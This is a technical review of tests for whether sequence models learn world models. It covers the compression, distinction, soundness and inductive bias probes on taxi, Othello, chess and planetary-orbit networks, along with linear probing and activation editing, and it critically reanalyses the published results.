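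The two networks differed just as clearly on detours, in which random legal moves replaced 10% of a network's choices. The tournament network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the network trained on generated games completed 97%. So a next-move predictor can recover nearly all of a game's structure if its training data include enough unusual positions. Expert players leave most legal moves unplayed, so their games provide little evidence that those moves are legal.

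The third test used seating puzzles for three people and three chairs. A history is a list of clues, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues allow. Two lists that allow the same arrangements are equivalent, so any further clue should be possible after both or after neither. The researchers asked eight language models of the time to judge whether further clues were possible, and let them reason in writing before answering.

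GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but its compression precision was only 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Across the eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 to 0.53 for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current systems.

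Even for those models, a low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the underlying situation. A model that reasons well but makes occasional mistakes would also score badly, because the test compared up to five further clues for each state and gave a score of 0 if the model's verdicts differed on any of them. Suppose a model judges each clue correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It would give the same verdict after both histories on 82% of clues, but on all five clues only 37% of the time.

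### How much depends on the threshold

The probability threshold for a permitted move creates a similar problem in the taxi test. Suppose a legal turn is rare in the training routes because it leads away from the destination. If a network gives this turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after an equivalent one, its forecasts almost agree, but the pair fails because only the first probability is above the threshold.

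Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with other thresholds. For the random-walk network, compression precision was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. Distinction recall was at least 0.97 with the first three thresholds but fell to 0.11 with the lowest, because the network permitted many illegal turns at that threshold.

The researchers conclude that every network is incoherent whichever threshold they use. This is convincing for the shortest-route network, whose distinction recall never rose above 0.29. For the random-walk network, a threshold of 0.01% gave a compression precision of 0.79, a distinction precision of 1.00 and a distinction recall of 0.97. That network's map is imperfect, but these scores suggest it is much better than the 0.50 in the main results implies.

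The threshold matters most for models trained on skilled play. Such a model should give a terrible but legal move a very low probability, so a poor test result can reflect the skill in the training games rather than a failure to learn the rules. This may explain part of the tournament network's score of 0.00 in Othello. It doesn't explain all of the network's weakness, because the network also failed the detour test, which has no threshold and uses only the move the network ranks highest.

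### Searching for a game that breaks the rules

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold. They fix how a network chooses its move, usually by taking the most probable one, and ask whether the network is sound. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history that leaves at least one. One counterexample disproves soundness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering the rules, since the program that always answers "stay" is sound. The test leads the network through unusual histories and checks for mistakes, rather than comparing two equivalent histories directly. A mistake may mean either that the network no longer tracks the board correctly or that it has learned a rule incorrectly.

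Each of the 24 chess networks was trained on one of six collections of games, using one of four methods. Three collections contained random legal games. The other three were high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games between the chess engine Stockfish and engines of varying strength, and human games from the website Lichess. Some networks learned only to predict the next move played, while others learned to spread their probability over all the legal moves. Half of the networks of each kind were trained together with a board probe to try to improve their record of the position.

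In the original search, a program plays white and steers towards the single most probable illegal reply. A variant adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, and the table shows how often this variant succeeded.

| Training games | Next move | Next move, with probe | All legal moves | All legal moves, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
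| 10 million random | 99.4% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 64.4% | 66.1% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| 16 million Lichess | 48.1% | 41.7% | 95.1% | 94.7% |

None of the networks was sound. The researchers also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA architecture, and these were unsound too. The original search succeeded against each of them in at least 64.6% of games.

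More training data delayed failure. Against networks trained to predict the next move in random games, the original search needed about 21 moves on average to cause a failure when the training collection was the smallest and about 52 when it was the largest. The results also depended on the opponent. An opponent that always chose the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability, as in the harshest taxi detours, succeeded in 51.6% of games against the next-move network trained on ten million random games. The original search succeeded almost twice as often, so testing with detours alone would have made this network look much sounder than it is.

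Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. A network can also lose by predicting that the game is over when it isn't. For the network just mentioned, this happened in 50.2% of games against the original search, while illegal moves accounted for 44.5%. In the Lichess collection, about 70% of games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns. A network that predicts an early end to such games may be describing human behaviour correctly, although it counts as a mistake in the test. But Balogh and Jelasity found that illegal moves were the main cause of failure in almost all other cases.

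Game length also complicates the comparison. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks, especially those trained on all legal moves with large collections of games, abruptly became unreliable beyond that length. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks have no record of the board independent of game length. But a network that tracks the board well could also fail because it was never trained on such long sequences.

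### Boards that can be read but have little effect

Balogh and Jelasity used the probes to test whether the networks' mistakes came from representing the board incorrectly. They tried another opponent, which chose the legal move that would maximize the probe's errors in reading the board. It increased those errors but was a weak opponent, and against some networks it was less successful than one that played the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability.

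When networks trained on the three largest collections made illegal moves in these games, the moves were usually also illegal on the board that the probe read. Only 2–19% would have been legal there. Training the probe together with the network made the probe's readings nearly perfect on the larger collections but hardly made the networks sounder.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks, the boards read by the probes have no causal role in choosing the next move. Their evidence comes from probes on the last layer, so it doesn't rule out that a network uses a record of the board in earlier layers and leaves a trace of it in the last layer that no longer affects the output.

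### Rare counterexamples and average behaviour

How much a counterexample matters depends on who or what chooses the histories. The next-move network trained on ten million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time on ordinary test games of about 97 moves. If its mistakes were independent, about 13% of games would contain at least one illegal move. A user who needs a single next move could reasonably ignore that error rate, but someone who needs whole games without mistakes could not, even if no opponent is looking for the network's weaknesses.

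The search's success rate measures how easy it is to make the network fail by choosing legal moves. It doesn't estimate how often the network fails in ordinary use, because the histories the search finds may be extremely rare. The success rate is more useful when an opponent can choose the inputs or when the model will face situations unlike its training data. If the model will only continue typical games, its average performance on those games is more informative.

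Both kinds of test need a program that encodes the rules. The compression and distinction scores also require finding different histories that lead to exactly the same state, which is easy on a street map with a finite number of intersections. The chess search only needs a list of legal moves after each history, so it also works for rules that no finite list of states can capture. No list of states or legal moves exists for ordinary text or for video of a street.

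Even a complete set of rules may not be enough to tell situations apart if the world is noisy. Suppose an observer of the five-position row sometimes mishears the agent's words and can report any word at any position. Every sequence of reports is then possible from every position, so the boundary between any two positions is empty. Positions 2 and 3 still differ, because "left, left" is more likely from position 3, but a test that only separates permitted moves from forbidden ones can't detect this.

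## What does the model conclude from a little new data?

Two models can predict an environment equally well and still learn different things from the same new facts. For example, a model of the five-position row that keeps two separate records for position 2 may update only one of them when it learns of a door there. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and colleagues, introduces a test based on this difference, called the inductive bias probe.

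A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several rules fit the data. Every learner needs one, because a huge number of rules can fit the same hundred examples. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner beats another on average over all possible rules, so a learner that is good at finding some rules must be worse at finding others. If a network has learned the states of a world, it should favour rules whose answer depends only on the state.

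### How the probe works

The tester needs a pretrained network, which has already learned to predict sequences from the environment, and a proposal for what the environment's states are. In the simplest version there are finitely many states, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Toss a coin for every state to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 histories at random and give each one the label of the state it leads to.
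3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, which means training it further so that it outputs the label.
4. Record the labels that this copy predicts for a fixed set of other histories.
5. Start again with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The probe doesn't measure how many labels are right. A small dataset may say nothing about some states, and then either label is a reasonable guess. The tester looks instead at whether predictions for two histories agree. Write m_D(x) for the label that the copy trained on dataset D gives to history x. The two scores are averages over datasets and pairs of histories:

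R-IB = the share of cases with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), when x and x′ lead to the same state

D-IB = the share of cases with m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′), when x and x′ lead to different states

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Their requirements are similar to those of the compression and distinction scores, but they apply to what a network learns from new data rather than to the moves a trained network permits.

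On the row of five positions, suppose the coin tosses label positions 2 and 3 with 0 and the others with 1. The examples then include "right" with the label 0. A learner that tracks the position will also predict 0 for "right, stay" and "right, right, left", because both also lead to position 2. If the next coin toss for position 2 gives 1, all these predictions change to 1.

The table gives the scores of four imaginary learners, assuming that every position appears among the examples and that all ten pairs of different positions count equally.

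| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts the same label | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses separately for every history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goes only by which moves are legal | 1 | 0.35 |

The ideal D-IB is 0.5 because two coin tosses agree half the time. All three words are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so the learner in the last row can't distinguish those positions and gives them all the label that is most common among their examples. Three of the ten pairs therefore never get different labels, and the other seven do half the time, so the learner's D-IB is 0.35. The guesser does as well as the ideal learner on D-IB, so a high D-IB may be just noise unless R-IB is high too. For their published results, Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

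### Worlds with continuous states

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so the general version of the probe measures how closely two predictions go together. For histories x and x′, the extrapolative predictability is

I(x, x′) = − min over h of the average over D of loss(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))

Here h is a function that converts one prediction into an estimate of the other, and the tester chooses the family of functions it comes from. In the planet experiment, that family contained only the identity function and the loss was the squared error, so I(x, x′) is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions.

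The tester also fits an oracle to the same datasets. The oracle is a simple learner, such as a linear function, that takes the true state as its input. The tester groups pairs of histories by how predictable they are from each other under the oracle, then averages the network's predictability within each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, its averages equal the oracle's, and plotting one against the other gives a 45-degree line. The result also depends on the choice of oracle, because the tester has to decide which functions of the state count as simple.

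### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. As Vafa points out in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), both had models that worked well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones. Vafa and his colleagues wanted to know whether what a network learned from orbits would carry over to new tasks as Newton's ideas did.

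They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and treated each bin as a token. The training set contained 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position, and its R² on held-out data was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

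For the probe, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a linear function of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The copies of the model fine-tuned on these datasets often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones. The results were still poor when they pretrained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, then fine-tuned it on two labelled points from every trajectory it had to complete.

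The researchers also tested gravity directly. By Newton's law, the force on a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted both the size and the direction of the force poorly at the other points. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and none was close to Newton's law.

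An oracle that received the true state predicted the forces well by averaging the two most similar examples, and the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of its predictions. The labels were therefore enough for a learner that had the right state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but this may take the formulas too literally. All five samples are drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions for one test set. If no short formula fits those predictions, the search can return a different poor fit for each sample, whether or not the network uses several laws. The experiment shows more clearly that the network didn't learn Newton's law from these examples.

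The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying what those ten numbers measured. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, although the training data of all three surely covered gravity. The experiment used only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

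### The row and the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues ran the finite version of the probe on the row of positions and on Othello, with five types of network. The RNN and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward from one item to the next. Mamba and Mamba-2 do this too, but the transformer does not. For comparison, they also fine-tuned untrained networks of the same types on the same labels. Each table entry gives the untrained network's score on the rescaled measure, then the pretrained network's.

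| Network | Row, R-IB | Row, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

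On the row, pretraining made every network more consistent about histories that lead to the same position. The networks did well on rows of two or three positions but worse as the rows got longer, and the transformer did consistently worse than the others. At five positions, the transformer's R-IB was only 0.48, although its top-ranked move was always legal.

In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no better than the untrained one at sorting ten-move openings by board. Its R-IB was the same within the margin of error, and its D-IB was lower, even though over 99% of its top predictions were legal moves.

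The transformer had still learned something useful about the board. The researchers also trained the networks on three new tasks that depend on the position, such as predicting whether black or white has more pieces. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on that task from 75% to 96% and helped all five types of network on all three tasks.

Vafa and colleagues report that the probe's scores correlate with success on these tasks. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations have the same sizes but are all negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. One reason is that a noisy network can get a high ratio. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio because its D-IB is 0.99, yet it was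 among the least accurate networks on every task. The correlations remain negative without it. These results therefore don't support using the ratio to predict how well a network will adapt.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. A single pair of scores is hard to interpret without a comparison under the same settings.

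### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by which moves are legal rather than by the full state of the board, like the last learner in the table for the row. To check, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. For the transformer, the scores in Othello were 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the other pairs. On the row, they were 0.63 and 0.71. In both worlds, all five types of network were worse at separating states with the same legal moves.

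In a second experiment, which supports the same conclusion, the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board after each move. The predicted boards often had pieces of the wrong colour, but frequently these wrong boards had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

Next-move training makes this kind of grouping likely, since the network has to predict a legal move at every step. But a network that completely merged states with the same legal moves would soon make illegal moves, so any network that keeps making legal ones has to store the difference somewhere. The scores for these states are also well above zero. The networks seem to keep the distinction between them but use it less when they learn something new.

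### Kepler's variables instead of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a reason for the planet network's failure to learn about forces in how it receives positions. The network treats each of 7,000 bins as a separate word, represented by a list of 768 numbers that are random at first. It therefore has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, such as bins 3,000 and 3,001.

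Liu and colleagues tested how well the original network had learned this by fitting a linear function from these lists to the true coordinates. The R² was about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 astronomical units, that means a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When they used the function to plot a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't work out distances, and so can't work out gravity. But they acknowledge that the network may store the map in a form that no linear function can recover. Its accurate forecasts suggest that it does distinguish nearby positions in some way.

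In a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the predictions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to errors that accumulate when the network predicts from its own outputs. In their tests, these errors often made the predicted planet fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Their remedy, noisy-context training, adds small random errors to the past positions that the network receives but still scores its forecast against the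 true next position, so the network learns to continue correctly from a slightly wrong history. With the right amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates beat those with bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they could lose when the dataset was large, which may explain the earlier result.

Even then, the network didn't represent forces precisely. The last change was to limit how far back it could look. For small time steps Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

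next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current / r³

The positions are vectors measured from the star, r is the planet's distance from it, and GM is the strength of the star's gravity. The last term is the acceleration that the force causes, multiplied by (Δt)². A network given only two positions needs this term, or something equivalent, but with a hundred it can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

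Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and measured which quantities a linear function could read from their activations. They looked for the force and for properties of the ellipse, such as its length, its width and the direction of its long axis. The approximate R² values were:

| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

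Networks with intermediate contexts fell in between. The longer context also gave lower prediction error over many steps, probably because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Choosing the network with the best forecasts would therefore have meant choosing one with Kepler's variables rather than Newton's.

The short context worked partly because the task was easier than the original one. Every planet in this dataset orbits a star of the same mass, so two positions are enough to determine the next. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the stars differ in mass, so a model needs at least one more position, or some other clue to the mass, to determine how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also used a single time interval instead of two. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their force-based network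 would learn Newton's law from a few labels.

### One state, two descriptions

A network can fail a test for Newton's variables because it uses Kepler's, which are also correct. When all stars have the same mass, a planet's ellipse, its place on that ellipse and its direction of travel determine its velocity, and its position and velocity determine the ellipse. Both descriptions therefore group the histories of an undisturbed planet into the same states.

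The finite version of the inductive bias probe can't tell such descriptions apart, because it depends only on which histories share a state, but the version for continuous states can. In the planet experiment, its oracle generalizes along linear functions of position, velocity and mass, few of which are simple functions of an ellipse's length and width. A learner that works with ellipses would draw different conclusions from the same 100 examples and score badly, even if it had complete information about the state. The original network's poor result is evidence that it doesn't favour simple functions of Newton's variables, but doesn't show that the network lacks the state. No one has shown that this network uses ellipses either, since Liu and colleagues found them in their own networks, which they had trained on different inputs.

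The choice of variables matters when the task changes. If a passing star disturbs a planet, its old ellipse no longer predicts its path, but the law of force still applies once the new star is included. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs a mechanism like this law to predict situations far outside its training data. They compared forecasts only on undisturbed orbits, where those based on ellipses were more accurate.

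### Does fine-tuning reveal structure or change it?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to test. A poor result may mean that the network never learned the structure or that fine-tuning damaged it, and a good result may reflect something the network learned only during fine-tuning.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the planet experiment and found signs that fine-tuning damaged what the pretrained transformer had learned. They first left the transformer unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network instead, and 0.65 when they retrained only the last layer. A linear function of the raw input gave 0.45,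 so the input alone doesn't explain the probe's success.

Internò and colleagues then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers had hardly changed, but the activations in the deeper layers were very different. The planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while the masses were as easy to read as before. They think the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, pushed the network towards shortcuts.

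This may well explain the failure on our own solar system, which has only one star and for which the researchers gave the network fewer than a hundred labelled points. It doesn't explain the strange formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their own probe isn't Newton's law either. It adds an expression in r and the star's mass to a 1/r² term, whereas Newton's law multiplies that term by the masses.

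In a simulation of exploding stars, the same researchers found the opposite error. None of their networks had learned to predict the explosions well, and linear probes for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. A tester who saw only the second number might think the original network already had knowledge that it actually acquired during the test. To guard against this mistake, a tester can fine-tune an untrained network of the same type on the same labels, because pretraining can't be the source of anything that the untrained network does equally well.

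The disagreement is partly about what counts as having learned a law. A linear probe on an unchanged network shows that information about the force is available. The inductive bias probe shows whether the network uses such information when it learns a new task by a particular method, which people who adapt pretrained models to scientific problems need it to do. A network can pass the first test and fail the second, but that failure depends on both the network and the fine-tuning method, so a gentler method might give a better result.

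Changes to pretraining can also help. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about the same size on planetary orbits and then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary next-token training gave an average of 0.337 over 16 cases. The average rose to 0.544 for a network that received positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own activations would change as the planet moved. The advantage remained when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning.

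Even the better score is low for such an easy question, since the force always points from the planet to the star and the network's input contains the information needed to find that direction. The score also comes from a single pretraining run. A different network, with an added component for the geometry of pairs of bodies, forecast orbits most accurately in the main comparison. Its average squared error was less than half that of the network that learned force directions best.

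## Can the world's state be read from the model's activations, and does the model use it?

Most of the tests described so far examine a network's outputs. A tester can also use a probe to check whether the activations contain the world's state. Because activations can contain information that never affects the output, an internal intervention is also needed to check whether the output depends on that state.

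### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an Othello network keeps track of the square C3. The tester runs the network on many games and records the activations x at one layer after each move, along with what is really on C3: a black piece, a white piece or nothing. In the best-studied network, x is a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe computes three weighted sums of these numbers, one for each answer, and turns them into probabilities:

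p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W is a table of weights with 3 rows and 512 columns. The softmax function raises e to the power of each sum and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts W to give the correct answers a high probability and leaves the network unchanged. The tester then counts how often the probe's most probable answer is right in games the probe was not trained on. The tester trains a separate W for each square at each layer.

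For a continuous quantity, such as a ball's position, the probe is a single weighted sum of the activations, usually scored by R² on held-out data.

A non-linear probe is a small neural network. It can find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also do more of the computation itself.

### What a good score has to beat

Reading the state of an Othello board from a model's activations with 80% accuracy may mean very little, because much of the board can be guessed without them. The board fills up during the game, so a program that always answers "empty" for every square is right about half the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead guessed the most common content of each square after a given number of moves, and were right 61.8% of the time.

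A second comparison is with an untrained network of the same design. Its random weights still preserve some information about the moves, so a probe can recover something from it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Othello network, reports that linear probes were right about 72% of the time on an untrained network and at best about 80% on the trained one. Most of the trained network's score therefore didn't come from training.

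To compare a trained network fairly with an untrained one, the probes of both must be properly trained. In the tests by Nanda and colleagues, the probe of an untrained network was right only 34–37% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three answers and less often than always answering "empty". A properly trained probe should do at least as well as always answering "empty", so this baseline probably exaggerates the trained network's advantage.

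A tester can also shuffle the labels, pairing each set of activations with the answer for a different example. Any remaining score comes from chance or from the overall frequency of the labels. Shuffling only within groups is stricter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models for a property that was more common early in a text. A probe could have scored well from position alone, so the paper shuffled labels only among examples from the same position. In Othello, a tester could swap boards only between games of the same length.

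Shuffling doesn't rule out that a powerful probe memorizes a rule that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their probes read grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from the activations of language models. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. No language model has a reason to compute these categories, so the probe has to learn them itself. They then defined:

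selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did and were more selective, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be solved by pure memorization, whereas real grammar requires context, because "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure, the method was the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested that it was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum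 Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of memorization requires more bits.

Restricting probes to linear functions limits memorization but doesn't prevent it. Othello, for example, has only 60 possible moves. If a tester gave each move a random label and trained a linear probe on 512 activations to predict the latest move's label, the probe could probably fit all 60. Its success would show only that the network stores the latest move.

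### From black and white to "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues trained their main network on 20 million random games, which reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained another network without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. In games outside its training data, this network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

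Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Whether a square is empty follows directly from the list of moves. If the probe got all the empty squares right, it identified the colour of only about 60% of the pieces, when guessing would get half. Non-linear probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 25% for non-linear probes of an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

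Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had done poorly on the same network because of how the pieces were labelled. With black and white as labels, their linear probes never exceeded 75% accuracy, though their non-linear probes reached 98.7%. Linear probes reached 99.6% in the best layer when the labels instead marked whether each piece belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

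A linear probe can fail to tell whether a piece is black or white even when the activations contain enough information to determine it. Let m be +1 if a piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The piece is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose the activations contain m and t separately, and a linear probe computes am + bt + c, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The probe's outputs for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2c, so c must be positive. Its outputs for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also sum to 2c, so c must be negative, and no weights can satisfy both conditions. A non-linear probe can compute the product m × t. Two linear probes, one for black's turns and one for white's, would also be enough.

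The new labels suit the task because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is and the rules treat both players alike. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the result and found that linear probes work even on an Othello network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

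A probe's results therefore depend on the vocabulary the tester chooses. The first linear probes correctly showed that the network had no linear record of black and white, but this was little evidence about whether it had a linear record of the board in other terms. A rotated state, or an ellipse in place of a force, can mislead a tester in the same way. A good vocabulary is also hard to recognise in advance. Nanda and colleagues found that the network linearly represents which pieces the latest move flipped, although describing the current board doesn't require that information.

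Accuracy per square can also make a reading look better than it is. An error rate of 1.7% means an average of about one wrong square per 64-square board. For the network trained on tournament games, the best non-linear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares, or about six per board. That network did badly in the compression and detour tests, and an inaccurate record of the board may be part of the reason, although a better choice of labels might have reduced the probe's errors.

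### Editing the board

Probes could read the boards from the activations of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested, but those boards seemed to have little effect on the next move. Researchers tested whether the Othello network uses its board by changing the activations and checking whether its predictions changed as the rules require.

Suppose a piece on E6 belongs to the opponent. The tester edits the activations until the probe classifies that piece as "mine" and gives the same output as before for every other square. If the network uses the information that the probe detects, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on this altered board, even though the input moves are unchanged.

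Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most improved the match between the probe's reading and the desired board. Editing a single layer would probably have failed, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still contain the old board. They therefore edited the activations for the latest move at a chosen layer and then again at every layer after it. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method:

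x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction the linear probe associates with the square's new content, and α scales p. This addition was made at every layer.

Both methods used the same 1,000 test cases, each with a game in progress and a target board. For a target board with N legal moves, the number of errors is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The table gives the average number of errors.

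| Change to the board | No edit | Step-by-step edit | Adding a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a piece's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a piece | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Because both lists have N moves, each illegal move in the network's list also leaves out a legal one and so counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors means about one illegal move in every 20 edited boards. The edits also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the network can't have been recalling training games.

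This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score, because the researchers predicted from the rules which moves should appear, and those moves appeared. But the test covers only the next move, so it doesn't show that the network would update the edited board correctly as the game goes on. The edit also changes the activations at every layer, which can override what the network would otherwise have computed there.

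### Several games in one network

A network's record of the board might be useful only for one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant, so the network had to infer the game from the moves. In one variant, a capture flips only the two pieces at the ends of the captured line. In another, players can place a piece next to any of their own, and captured pieces disappear from the board. The networks' predictions were close to ideal for both games in every mixture.

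The researchers trained separate probes for the two games in the same network, then edited boards in one game with the probe from the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with the matching probe. For the first variant, the two probes' directions were almost the same, with an average cosine of about 0.95 in early and late layers (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). For the game with disappearing pieces, the average cosine was only about 0.67.

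In that second case, the borrowed probe may have worked only because its direction overlaps with the matching probe's, so its success is weaker evidence of a shared board than it may seem. A push along the borrowed probe's direction also moves the activations about two thirds as far along the matching probe's direction, and the researchers pushed hard, at all eight layers, without fully optimizing the strength. Still, a network with two entirely separate boards would have shown no such overlap.

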